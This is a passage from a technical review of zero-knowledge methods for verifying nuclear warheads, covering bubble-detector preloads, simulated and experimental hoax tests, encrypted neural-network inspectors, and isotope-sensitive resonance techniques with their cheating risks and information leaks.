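For ten items and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. A host that has decided to cheat has no reason to fake only one warhead in the first section's batch of 26, because 25 fakes are as likely to pass as one. The batch had seemed to discourage large-scale cheating because two fakes are much easier to catch than one.

The inspector's choice does not expose cheating if all the containers are empty and the detectors have no preload, because every count is still about N_max. Marleau and colleagues suggest letting the inspector bring an object that should fail the test. But a failed test reveals part of the preload, so the two sides would first need a way to report a failure without showing the counts.

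### Which changes the simulations detected

The bubble-detector simulations used the British Test Object, a set of nested shells about 19 cm across that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. It contains polystyrene, graphite, aluminum, steel and 7.75 kg of tungsten, but no nuclear material.

In the 2013 simulation, the hoax had lead rings instead of tungsten ones, and N_max was 1,000. Glaser and colleagues squared each detector's difference from 1,000 and averaged the squares. For a genuine item, the average should be about 1,000, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1 percent of hoaxes passed. Other standard tests needed up to 150 detectors.

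Inspectors would test every failed item again. If the two tests are independent, a genuine item fails both only once in 400 inspections. But retesting also gives a hoax a second chance to pass, which raises its maximum chance of passing from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

Detecting smaller changes takes more bubbles, because the noise grows only as the square root of the count:

| N_max | Typical noise in one detector | Share of the total |
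|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 71 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The 2014 simulations repeated the replacement of tungsten with lead with an N_max of 5,000. They also included a subtler case where the host removes 543 grams of tungsten, 7 percent of the total, from one tenth of the outer ring. According to the INMM workshop paper, an N_max of 1,000 can be enough for large removals and substitutions. A local change is harder to detect because it affects only a few detectors.

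Unusual counts caused by a real change tend to lie close together, so their positions can help the inspector detect it. The 2013 tests ignore position, however, so the host could shuffle the detectors before the inspector reads them. If two genuine warheads differed slightly, the inspector might then notice a difference but wouldn't learn where it was. Without the positions, though, a hoax that differs from a real warhead in only one area is harder to catch.

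A more serious weakness is that the fast-neutron method has difficulty distinguishing isotopes. Neutrons of 14 MeV cause fission in uranium-235 and uranium-238 at similar rates, so a host might replace weapons-grade uranium with depleted uranium of the same shape undetected. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes the method as "not fully sensitive to isotopic hoaxes" for this reason.

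Glaser and Goldston therefore simulated a second measurement with slower neutrons, below about 0.3 MeV, which readily split plutonium-239 and uranium-235. The fission neutrons are faster than the beam, so detectors that respond only above 0.5 MeV count them but not the beam. The test object was a plutonium ball 8 cm across, and the share of plutonium-239 was 93.7 percent in the real object and 81.2 percent in the hoax. *Two-Color Neutron Detection for Zero-Knowledge Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Yan, 2015) reports preliminary simulations in which a similar setup distinguished well between materials.

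This measurement also shows how much the preload reduces sensitivity. The ball produced only about 1,540 bubbles per detector, and Glaser and Goldston set N_max at 10,000 to hide this number. The noise in the total was then 100 bubbles, compared with 39 for the signal alone. The inspector would need more than six times as many measurements to reach the same precision as without a preload.

### Neural networks as inspectors

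Later researchers have simulated inspections in which a neural network analyzes the data. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, use gamma rays instead of neutrons, because each isotope absorbs and re-emits them at characteristic energies. Their network reduces the spectra of the reference and the inspected item to two short lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. The network runs on data under *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate an encrypted answer from encrypted numbers without decrypting anything.

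An independent authority runs the network. The encryption hides the spectra from the authority, and the inspector is not meant to see them either. The authority keeps the network secret from the host, which could otherwise search for fake spectra that the network accepts. Turturica and Iancu leave how to handle the decryption keys for future work, although anyone with both the key and the data could read the spectra.

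Encrypted calculation is slow, so the test used only a reduced network that takes data from one point on the object and one detector. Running the 34 test cases took about 350 hours on a single processor thread. The network classified every case correctly without encryption and 93.4 percent with it.

That figure overstates the encrypted network's performance. The network accepted no hoaxes but rejected 22.5 percent of the genuine items. These errors had less effect on the overall accuracy because, judging by the percentages, only 10 of the 34 cases were genuine. Turturica and Iancu argue that a false alarm would merely lead to a more thorough check, but a host would hardly accept closer examination of nearly a quarter of its genuine warheads. The hoax result is also narrow, since all the test cases were isotopic variations on one warhead model.

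This scheme's secrecy depends on the encryption and on the electronics that handle the spectrum before encrypting it. If someone kept a copy of the encrypted data, the encryption would have to remain unbroken for as long as the design was sensitive, perhaps for decades. With a correct preload, by contrast, the final counts contain no secret to decrypt.

A Chinese proposal aims to do without the reference warhead. So far it exists only as a simulation, although the press reported it under headlines such as The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025). *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, simulates a source of neutrons below 1 MeV, which cause fission mainly in uranium-235. The fission neutrons pass through a polyethylene board with 400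 holes before they reach an array of bubble detectors. The host fills 60 percent of the holes with polyethylene rods in a pattern it keeps secret from the inspector. The rods scatter the neutrons, so the counts no longer show the round shape of the warhead.

The network learns from simulated examples to detect whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. In one fake, Lyu and colleagues reduced the share of uranium-235 from 96 to 49 percent, and in another they removed 4 kg of the 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Both fakes produced visibly fewer fission neutrons. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the network was right.

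The simulations also included loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the warhead, which the network is supposed to accept as genuine. The paper presents this as evidence that the method protects the design. It suggests that the verdict depends little on shape, but it also makes the method an attribute check for uranium, so a state with spare weapons-grade uranium could pass it and keep the warhead.

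The board also hides less than a preload does. Lyu and colleagues keep the share of filled holes constant so that the overall signal strength stays comparable between runs. The inspector, who enters the counts into the network, could therefore estimate the amount of uranium-235 from the total count. The inspector might also recover part of the shape by averaging runs with different hole patterns. Lyu and colleagues compare images made with and without the board but offer no simulator or other proof of zero knowledge.

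### What the simulations leave out

The simulated bubble detectors have constant sensitivity, but the sensitivity of real ones changes with temperature, which matters if it happens between the preload and the inspection. If the detectors became 3 percent more sensitive in that time, with N_max at 1,000, one near the edge of the warhead would collect 27 extra bubbles and one behind the thick part only 9. The noise of 32 bubbles would hide this difference in a single measurement, but averaging a hundred measurements would reduce the noise to about 3 and reveal a faint image of the warhead.

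An error in the preload can leak information in the same way. The host bases the preload on its own radiographs, which are also noisy, and any error recurs in every inspection that uses the same estimate. Philippe and colleagues therefore want the host to average many radiographs first.

The 2013 simulation also ignored neutrons that bounce back from the walls. It assumed that every object received the same dose and that nobody can tell old bubbles from new ones. An inspector who could tell them apart could count the preload separately and work out the secret image. Glaser raised this question in Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* and said his team would have to test it.

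As a safeguard, Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped while the host examines the detectors in private. If the host finds no leak, it releases the detectors, and the inspector can compare them with the film. Marleau and colleagues object that a host allowed to withhold results could also withhold those that expose its cheating, which would weaken the inspector's random choice.

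The genuine item in the bubble-detector simulations was an exact copy of the reference, so the results do not show how much tolerance real warheads would need. Only the host knows how much its warheads vary, and a host planning to cheat would have reason to exaggerate the variation, since a wider tolerance would make a hoax harder to detect.

The simulated hoaxes were also simple. In the British Test Object, the lead rings had the same dimensions as the tungsten ones, although a host trying to deceive an inspector would adjust them. By the figures for steel and aluminum above, 1.84 inches of aluminum attenuates neutrons as much as one inch of steel. The extra thickness might show from another direction, and the host has to build the hoax before the inspector chooses a direction. Philippe and colleagues assume that every hoax has some combination of direction and neutron energy at which it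 passes with probability at most β. The simulations do not establish β for a hoax designed by experts to pass from as many directions as possible.

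## The bubble-detector experiment

In 2016 Philippe and colleagues tested the preload method with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), a US government laboratory for fusion research. They used stacks of metal cubes in place of warheads. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* quotes Philippe calling the test the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof. He meant a proof about a physical object, since people could already carry out the card proofs for puzzles.

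### How droplets record neutrons

Each detector was a glass tube filled with gel that held about 4,000 droplets per cubic centimeter. The droplets were a tenth of a millimeter across and made of octafluorocyclobutane, a fluorocarbon that normally boils below 0 °C. Inside the gel it stays liquid at room temperature because nothing starts the boiling. A fast neutron can start it by hitting a nucleus, which recoils and deposits its energy within a tiny space. The resulting bubble is about six times as wide as the droplet.

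At 21 °C, gamma rays and neutrons below 1 MeV don't trigger the droplets. Only about 4 in 10,000 of the fast neutrons that cross the detector produce a bubble, so 120 bubbles mean that about 300,000 fast neutrons crossed it.

A pressure of 500 psi, about 34 times atmospheric pressure, turns the bubbles back into droplets in ten minutes. To check whether this changes the detectors, the researchers reset one batch between exposures and let bubbles accumulate in another. Resetting had no detectable effect on the counts.

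The detectors contain no secret after a successful inspection, so the inspector can reset some of them, expose them to the source again and confirm that they count correctly. A host would be unlikely to allow such a test on an information barrier that had just processed classified data. Before the inspection, the inspector can also pick some of the host's detectors at random and take them home, but only the host can examine a detector once it contains a preload.

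A commercial reader photographed each tube from several angles, and software counted the bubbles. The researchers checked the counts by eye on large prints. Using electronics at this stage is less risky than using them inside the detector, because the reader handles only the final total and both sides can recount the bubbles.

### Cubes under a hood

The neutron generator stood inside a thick plastic cylinder with a slot that let out a flat, fan-shaped beam. Seven detectors stood in a single row about 110 cm from the source, behind the test object. The researchers used only 14 MeV neutrons and viewed each object from only one direction.

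In a first run of the experiment, which Philippe, Goldston and colleagues describe in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, the reference item consisted of five two-inch cubes. One aluminum cube was on the left, two aluminum cubes were in the middle, one behind the other, and two steel cubes were on the right. Steel blocks more neutrons than aluminum, so the detectors on the right recorded fewer. In the 2016 experiment, an aluminum hood covered the cubes, as a container would cover a warhead.

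Acting as the host, the researchers first took ten radiographs of the reference item. They then preloaded the detectors by exposing them to the bare beam, put an object in the beam and exposed the detectors again for about four minutes. If the object matched the reference, each detector should then have contained about 120 bubbles. They did this ten times per object and added the results, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

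The researchers kept each exposure short because bubbles hide one another in photographs, and the more bubbles a tube already contains, the more likely a new one is to overlap an old one. They measured this effect and corrected for it.

### One genuine item and four hoaxes

The researchers tested five objects. For each, they calculated T, which measures how far the seven totals lie from 1,191 relative to the expected noise. T should average 7 for a genuine item. P is the probability that a genuine item would produce a T at least as large as the one observed.

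| Object | T | P |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The genuine item passed, and noise could not plausibly explain the results for three of the hoaxes. The hoax that replaced steel with aluminum was a marginal case. About one genuine item in 77 would look at least as suspicious, so an inspector who rejects 5 percent of genuine items would reject this hoax, while one who rejects only 1 percent would accept it. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or repeated measurements for changes this small.

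If the true difference was as large as the measured one, an inspector with the 5 percent threshold would catch this hoax about two times in three. Much of the noise that protects it is avoidable, however. If N_ref is the number of bubbles a detector collects behind the reference item, the variance of the result has four parts:

- N_ref from exposing the inspected item
- N_max − N_ref from the preload
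- N_ref from the host's own radiographs of the reference
- N_max from calibrating the detectors, whose sensitivities differed by 3.7 percent

The first two add up to N_max, which gives the unavoidable Poisson noise of about 35 bubbles. All four together gave noise of 49 to 60 bubbles, depending on the position. More calibration and more reference radiographs would nearly eliminate the last two, which would at least halve the variance and raise the chance of catching the aluminum hoax above 90 percent.

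The evidence for secrecy is less direct, because a flat result with noise of 4 or 5 percent in each detector could still hide a faint image. The researchers therefore also checked whether the variance of the counts grew in proportion to their number, as the Poisson argument requires, and it did.

They also report an error of up to 2 percent in the preloads because they used a simplified formula for the exposure times. The error grows with the preload, which is larger behind thick parts of the object. For a preload of 800 bubbles, it could reach 16 bubbles, which is too few to notice in one inspection but enough to show a faint outline of the object if the same error recurred in a hundred inspections.

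### The host's best chance of evasion

The experiment tested all four hoaxes with detectors preloaded for the genuine pattern. It did not test a host that also supplies preloads matched to its hoaxes, but the results help to estimate how well this strategy would work.

Suppose there are n items, including the genuine reference, and s of them are hoaxes. If the number of false preloads differs from s, at least one item must receive the wrong kind of preload. This mismatch goes unnoticed with probability at most β, so the host does better to bring exactly s false preloads.

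The inspector then assigns the preloads at random. The s false ones can end up with any s of the n items, and the number of possible combinations is C(n, s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!). Only one combination hides every hoax. In all the others there is a mismatch, so the host escapes with probability at most:

1/C(n, s) + β(1 − 1/C(n, s))

For ten items and β = 0.1, this gives:

| Hoaxes | Possible combinations | Host's chance of evasion |
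|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 19% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 12% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 11% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 210 to 252 | 10% |

The host's chance is greatest when s is 1 or n − 1, because C(n, s) then has its smallest value, n. This gives the previous section's bound of 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). Three rounds with new preloads and new random assignments would reduce the 19 percent to 0.7 percent.

The formula somewhat overstates the host's chance of escaping detection. If a hoax receives a genuine preload, a genuine item must receive a false one, so any mismatch comes with at least one other. If the noise in the two results is independent, both go unnoticed with probability at most β², and the host's chance falls from 19 to about 11 percent.

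The formula may be too optimistic in two other ways. First, β can be larger than 0.1. By the estimate above, it was about 0.35 for the aluminum hoax, which would give a host with ten items up to a 42 percent chance of escaping detection. Second, the formula assumes that the inspector has chosen a direction and neutron energy at which the hoax looks different from a genuine item. If a hoax looked genuine in 19 of 20 possible combinations, a single randomly chosen measurement would expose the host only about 4 percent of the time.

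The host could also give every detector a preload halfway between the genuine one and the false one. Every item would then show half the difference, however the inspector randomly assigned the detectors, and the inspector would need about four times as many measurements to see it. Philippe and colleagues mention this strategy and rely on repeated testing to detect it.

### When a mismatch reveals the design

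If a hoax is tested with a genuine preload, each detector ends up with N_max − N_ref + N_hoax bubbles. The inspector knows N_max and can subtract it to get N_hoax − N_ref, the difference between the two radiographs. If the hoax is an empty container that hardly affects the beam, N_hoax is about N_max, and the inspector can use the failed inspection to work out N_ref for every detector, which gives the radiograph of the real warhead.

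A badly made preload can have a similar effect even if the item is genuine. Zero knowledge therefore protects only a host that follows the protocol and makes no serious mistakes.

Philippe and colleagues see this leak as a potential deterrent, since a host that cheats risks its secrets as well as its reputation. The deterrent is strongest against crude hoaxes, which an inspector would probably catch anyway. If a close copy of a warhead failed the test, the result would reveal only the slight differences between the two. The leak would therefore do least to deter the states best able to build a convincing hoax.

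An honest host also has to worry about its own errors. Marleau and colleagues note that security rules generally treat showing an inspector secret data as equivalent to handing it over, so removing the detectors after a failed test would not solve the problem. The leak could also harm other countries if it gave weapon design information to a state without nuclear weapons. On balance, the leak looks more like a defect with a useful side effect than a reason to choose this method.

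A genuine item that fails purely by chance reveals nothing, because its counts still come from the same Poisson distribution. But neither side can immediately tell such a failure from one caused by a misplaced object.

### More bubbles and finer images

Some of the simulations in the previous section assumed 5,000 bubbles per detector. At 120 bubbles per exposure, this would take 42 exposures and almost three hours of beam time for each item and direction, not counting the preloads. The Princeton group therefore looked for ways to count more bubbles at once in *Machine Vision for Imaging Bubbles* (Glaser, Philippe and colleagues, 2018). They filmed the tubes rotating, so that hidden bubbles came into view. A program looks for ellipses in each frame, then for the paths that bubbles follow as the tube turns, so it can identify a bubble that is visible only part of the time.

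The seven detectors used in 2016 also gave a very coarse image. In *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification* (2022), Jeon, Gilson and colleagues laid detector tubes across the beam behind an object whose opacity changed abruptly. The bubble density along the tubes changed at the corresponding point, which indicated a resolution of a few millimeters.

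This result also points to another possible leak, through the positions of the bubbles. If the edge of a warhead component casts its shadow across the middle of a tube that the host has preloaded evenly, the total will be correct but one half will contain more bubbles than the other. The 2016 protocol allows the inspector to see only the count, but photographs of the tubes would also show the positions. Measuring how much the gel expands, an alternative that Philippe and colleagues considered in the first run, would avoid this leak because it gives only a total.

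### Masks instead of preloads

To avoid preloading, Goldston, Gläser and colleagues, in *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, propose replacing the bubble detectors with a scintillator, a screen that glows where neutrons hit it. In the simpler version, the host attaches a printed transparency to the back of the screen, darkest where the most neutrons arrive, so that a camera behind it records an even glow if the item is genuine. In the other version, a second beam lights up an identical screen with no object in front of it. The light from this second screen passes through a printed complement of the warhead's image, and a half-silvered mirror combines that light with the light from the first screen.

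Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, PPPL and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, studied the simpler version in *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties*. They examined how well a laboratory system with a mask directly on the screen could remove spatial information from the picture. The mask works in real time, so the camera never receives the unprotected image.

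A mask can even out the brightness of the image more easily than its noise. Suppose 900 neutrons reach a point near the edge of the warhead and 300 reach a point behind a thick part. A mask that lets through a third of the light at the first point makes the two equally bright. But if one unit is the light from one neutron, the typical fluctuation is √900 / 3 = 10 units at the first point and √300 ≈ 17 units at the second. An inspector could therefore recognize the thick part by its larger fluctuations, unless camera noise hides the difference.

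The two-beam version comes closer to an even picture. If the open beam delivers 1,000 neutrons to each point, the fluctuations are about 30 near the edge and 28 behind the thick part. With a random preload, the fluctuations would be equal. The mask is also a lasting record of the secret image, so the host would have to guard or destroy it, whereas pressure erases the bubbles.

### The isotope objection

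None of these changes addresses the main objection to fast-neutron images. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tests a competing method from MIT, argues that such images alone cannot distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. At 14 MeV, the chance that a neutron hits a nucleus depends mainly on the size of the nucleus. A uranium-238 nucleus is only about 0.4 percent larger in radius than a uranium-235 nucleus, so the two isotopes look almost the same in these images, and more bubbles or viewing directions would hardly help.

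The Princeton group accepts this and has begun to test the second measurement it simulated, a count of fission neutrons. According to Princeton University's *Research Statement* (2024), experiments have become a major focus of the group's work since 2015 because real equipment behaves in ways that are hard to predict in simulations. A technician named the group's current neutron source Excalibur because its generator sits in the middle of a steel cylinder like a sword in a stone. The source can switch between the two kinds of measurement in under an hour.

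Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Experiment for Calibration with Uranium (Excalibur) Neutron Source*, measured the energies of the neutrons leaving the source. With a channel open through the steel, 70 percent of the neutrons have energies between 10 and 20 MeV, which suits radiography. With the channel closed, the steel slows the neutrons, and 89 percent have less than 0.8 MeV. These slower neutrons rarely split uranium-238. Bubble detectors don't register most of them but do record fission neutrons, which have about 1 to 4 MeV.

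Some of the neutrons in the remaining 11 percent of the beam also produce bubbles. When Jeon and colleagues switched to slow neutrons in their 2022 tests, the bubble rate fell roughly as much as simulations predicted. A host can allow for the remaining background in the preload, but it still adds noise.

The group next measured real materials, as reported in *Fissile Isotope Detection as a Complement to Zero Knowledge Neutron Radiography* (Jeon, Gilson and colleagues, 2024). They placed a neutron spectrometer to the side of the beam and shielded it from the source with steel bars. Depleted uranium gave a stronger signal at the energies of fission neutrons than stainless steel, aluminum, lead or polyethylene. This showed that the equipment could distinguish uranium from the other materials, but not yet that it could distinguish one uranium isotope from another.

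*Optimizing a detection system for fissile material in nuclear disarmament verification* (2026) reports measurements on depleted uranium and on blocks enriched to 16 percent uranium-235, using a spectrometer and bubble detectors. The measurements and simulations confirmed that the system worked as designed. Weapons-grade uranium is much more enriched and should produce a larger contrast with depleted uranium, but a hoax with slightly too little uranium-235 would be harder to detect. The measurements were of single blocks and did not yet test a full inspection, which would combine the fission signal with a preload and a random choice by the inspector. Other groups use signals that identify isotopes more directly, such as the neutron resonances that Kowitt and colleagues use.

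## Experiments that distinguish isotopes

Fast neutrons interact with uranium-235 and uranium-238 in nearly the same way, but photons and slow neutrons of certain energies do not. Every nucleus has a fixed set of energy levels, and it is far more likely to absorb a photon or a slow neutron that brings exactly the energy needed to reach one of them. Physicists call this a *resonance*. The levels depend on the number of neutrons in the nucleus as well as the number of protons, so each isotope has its own set of resonances. These are some of the useful ones:

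| Isotope | Photon energy | Neutron energy |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 1.733 MeV | 8.8 eV |
| Uranium-238 | 2.176 MeV | 6.7 eV |
| Plutonium-239 | 2.431 MeV | 7.8 eV |

When a beam with a broad range of energies passes through an object, the beam's energy spectrum comes out with a notch at each resonance of the isotopes inside. The more of an isotope the beam crosses, the deeper that isotope's notches. An inspector who saw the notches directly could calculate what the object contains, so researchers at MIT put a second piece of material with a secret composition in the beam. The inspector sees only the combined effect of the object and this material, which is an example of *physical encryption*.

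### The foil protocol

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed such a method with photons. It does not rely on electronics or software to protect the secret. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The host prepares a foil that contains the isotopes of interest, in amounts that the inspector doesn't know.
2. An electron beam hits a metal target and produces photons with a broad range of energies. They pass through the reference item, which absorbs many of those at its resonances.
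3. The remaining photons hit the foil. Its nuclei absorb photons at the same resonances and re-emit them in all directions, a process known as *nuclear resonance fluorescence*.
4. Detectors at the side record the photons from the foil. Thick lead blocks their view of the item.
5. The two sides replace the reference item with the candidate, leave the foil in place and measure again. The inspector compares the two spectra.
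6. They repeat the comparison from other, randomly chosen directions, with a new foil each time.

If the candidate contains too little uranium-235, more photons at the uranium-235 resonances reach the foil, and the corresponding peaks in the spectrum are too high. The inspector can also tell that the foil contains uranium-235, because without it there would be no such peaks.

### One equation with two unknowns

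Suppose the item and the foil contain a single isotope. If we treat the resonance as one exact energy and leave out the geometry, the height R of its peak is:

```
R = C × e^(−μD) × (1 − e^(−νX))
```

D is the thickness of the isotope in the item, and X is its thickness in the foil. C depends on the beam and the detectors, while μ and ν depend on how strongly the materials absorb photons. The first exponential is the share of resonant photons that get through the item, and the bracket is the share that the foil then absorbs.

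For example, if one layer is the thickness that stops half of the resonant photons, an item of one layer and a foil of one layer give a peak of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25 percent of C. An empty container with a foil of 0.42 layers gives the same peak, and so does an item of 1.5 layers with a foil of 1.77 layers. Even an inspector who knows C, μ and ν has one equation with two unknowns and cannot solve for D. He does learn that D is less than two layers, because a thicker item would keep the peak below 25 percent of C with any foil.

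The comparison works because the foil stays the same. If the reference has thickness D₁ and the candidate D₂, the foil cancels out of the ratio of their peaks:

```
R₂ / R₁ = e^(−μ(D₂ − D₁))
```

The ratio is 1 for a genuine candidate, but for a hoax it reveals the difference in thickness. The foil, like a preload, therefore protects only a host whose claim is true. The equation also shows why the inspector must never measure the foil alone, and why each direction needs a new foil. Reusing a foil would let the inspector learn something about the item's shape from the ratio between two directions.

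### Lead in place of uranium

In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested the central measurement of this protocol at MIT. They represented the warhead with 3.2 mm of depleted uranium between two layers of plastic, which stood in for the explosives. The hoax had 5.3 mm of lead in place of the uranium, with the same mass per unit area to within 1 percent. They also built a reference with twice as much uranium and tested it against two hoaxes, one with lead in place of all the uranium and one with lead in place of half. The foil consisted of 3.2 mm of depleted uranium and 63.5 mm of aluminum.

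For each object they added up six uranium-238 peaks. The discrepancy is the difference from the reference, divided by its uncertainty:

| Object | Uranium signal | Discrepancy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Thin reference | 87.9 | |
| Same object, measured the next day | 99.4 | 1.7 |
| Lead hoax | 140.8 | 7.9 |
| Lead hoax, measured again | 153.4 | 9.8 |
| Thick reference | 59.0 | |
| Thick lead hoax | 109.9 | 10.7 |
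| Thick hoax, half lead | 84.6 | 4.6 |

If the inspector rejects any discrepancy above 3, the genuine candidate passes and all four hoaxes fail. A genuine item would fail this test by chance about once in 370 comparisons. Raising the threshold to 5 would make false alarms extremely rare, but the half-lead hoax would pass.

Vavrek and colleagues attribute most of the genuine candidate's discrepancy to day-to-day changes in the beam. The lead hoax also gave a higher signal when they measured it again, which fits this explanation. Quadrupling the beam time would halve the random error, but the same drift would then produce a discrepancy of about 3.5, and the genuine item would fail. A real inspection would need either a steadier beam or measurements of the reference and the candidate in quick succession.

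Outside the resonance peaks, the uranium and lead spectra were almost the same. An ordinary photon radiograph would therefore probably have missed the substitution.

### From thin plates to warheads

Each measurement took around an hour, but the objects were thin. The beam crossed 11 to 17 grams of material per square centimeter, compared with about 50 in a compact warhead and 200 in larger designs from the open literature. The strongest lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are also two to five times weaker than the uranium-238 lines in the experiment. With the same equipment, measuring a large warhead could take hundreds or thousands of times as long.

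Vavrek and colleagues therefore describe a dedicated facility that would cost about $5 million. It would have 30 detectors instead of three and a beam current of 5 milliamperes, 200 times the current they used. Their estimates of the beam time needed to detect a lead hoax at 5 standard deviations imply the following times for one item in one direction:

| Warhead model | Measuring time |
|---|---|
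| Compact, plutonium | 1.4 minutes |
| Large, uranium with a depleted-uranium layer | 16 minutes |
| Large, plutonium with a tungsten layer | 4 hours |
| Large, plutonium with a depleted-uranium layer | 5.3 hours |

Measuring the reference and one candidate from three directions would take 32 hours in the last case. The table counts only the time when detectors are ready to record. With a compact warhead in such a strong beam, each detector would be busy processing earlier photons about 90 percent of the time, so a 1.4-minute measurement would take 14 minutes. Larger warheads block more of the beam, which reduces this problem. More detectors would also reduce the radiation dose to the warhead, whereas a stronger beam would deliver the same dose in less time.

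In a doctoral thesis, Vavrek (2019) estimates that realistic measurements would take "on the order of hours". Signals predicted by a detailed simulation in the thesis differ from those measured in the experiment by 14 percent on average. An error of that size would hardly change the estimates above, although the comparison covers only thin objects.

### A mask that completes the warhead

Neutron resonances allow a simpler measurement, because a detector can record the transmitted neutrons directly. The neutrons start in short pulses, and the slower ones arrive later. A neutron's energy is E = m(d/t)²/2, where m is its mass, d the distance and t the travel time. Over 15 meters, a 10 eV neutron takes about 0.34 milliseconds and a 5 eV neutron about 0.49.

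Hecla and Danagoulian simulated such an inspection in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018). The host removes the plutonium pit from the warhead and places it in front of a *reciprocal mask*, a piece of plutonium that is thicker where the pit is thinner, so that every part of the beam crosses the same total thickness of plutonium. For example, if the pit is a hollow sphere with an outer radius of 5 cm and an inner radius of 4 cm, a neutron that flies through the center crosses 2 cm of plutonium, while one that grazes the edge of the cavity crosses 6 cm. To bring both totals to 7 cm, the mask must be 5 cm thick where the first neutron crosses it and 1 cm thick where the second does.

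The mask evens out the total thickness, as the preload evens out the bubble counts. In the simulation, the image was not perfectly flat because some neutrons scattered into the detector from the side, but it matched the image of a plain plutonium plate of the same total thickness. Hecla and Danagoulian made this comparison with 100,000 incident neutrons, enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium at 5 standard deviations. As with an inaccurate preload, averaging many inspections might still reveal a faint image.

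To hide the isotopic composition, the host adds a flat plate of plutonium with an unknown share of plutonium-239. The simulation found no significant difference between the spectra of these combinations:

| Plutonium-239 in the pit and mask (5 cm) | Plutonium-239 in the extra plate (2 cm) |
|---|---|
| 93% | 41% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 70% | nearly pure |

All three average about 78 percent. The inspector can find this average but cannot tell where the pit lies between 70 and 93 percent. A thicker plate would widen the range.

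Hecla and Danagoulian call the scheme zero-knowledge. The claim holds if the host builds every mask and plate to reach a total thickness and an average composition that both sides agreed on in advance, because a simulator then needs only those two values. If the host instead picks a plate at random, the average still depends partly on the pit, and the inspector learns a range for the pit's composition.

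### A box that passes from the front

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a simpler version with real neutrons at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They replaced the shaped mask with a stack of flat plates, called a filter, and the camera with a single detector that recorded one spectrum for the whole beam.

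The experiment used molybdenum in place of plutonium-239 and tungsten in place of plutonium-240 because no plutonium was available. The genuine item was a cylinder about 5 cm across, with 27 mm of molybdenum followed by 3 mm of tungsten, to imitate plutonium that is 90 percent plutonium-239. Two isotopic hoaxes had the same shape but more tungsten. A third hoax was a box with the same 27 mm and 3 mm layers as the genuine item. The beam was narrower than either object, so the box and the cylinder should look identical from the front.

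Each measurement lasted about five minutes, and each angle had its own filter. The p-value has the same meaning as P in the bubble-detector experiment, so a value near zero points to a hoax:

| Candidate | Angle | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half tungsten | 0° | 0.00 | reject |
| 90 percent tungsten | 0° | 0.00 | reject |
| Box | 0° | 0.42 | accept |
| Box | 45° | 0.00 | reject |
| Box | 90° | 0.00 | reject |
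| Genuine cylinder | 0° | 0.94 | accept |
| Genuine cylinder | 45° | 0.98 | accept |
| Genuine cylinder | 90° | 0.58 | accept |

The genuine cylinder passed at every angle, even though the researchers took it and the filters out between measurements and once had to restart the accelerator. This is better evidence of completeness than the photon experiment, where measurements visibly drifted from day to day.

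The box shows why measuring from one direction is not enough. The choice of angle also matters, because a box turned by only a few degrees would look much as it does from the front. The experiment did not test rotations between 0° and 45°. Some hoaxes would pass at any angle. For example, two hollow spheres with walls of the same thickness but different radii give the same signal from every direction if a narrow beam goes through their centers. Engel and Danagoulian therefore suggest also shifting the item sideways by a random distance.

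### When a second line solves the equation

A real spectrum contains several peaks for each isotope, and each peak adds an equation without adding an unknown. Return to the simplified formula and add a second resonance that absorbs photons less strongly, so that stopping half of them takes two layers instead of one. All four combinations below give the same first peak, but the second peak tells them apart:

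| Item (layers) | Foil (layers) | First peak | Second peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 1.77 | 25% | 27% |
| 1.9 | 3.90 | 25% | 38% |

An inspector who measured 25 and 21 percent could conclude that the item was one layer thick. Real peaks are noisier and depend on more quantities, but Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that such a calculation may be possible. It would be easiest with two lines of similar energy, because most of the other unknowns would then cancel.

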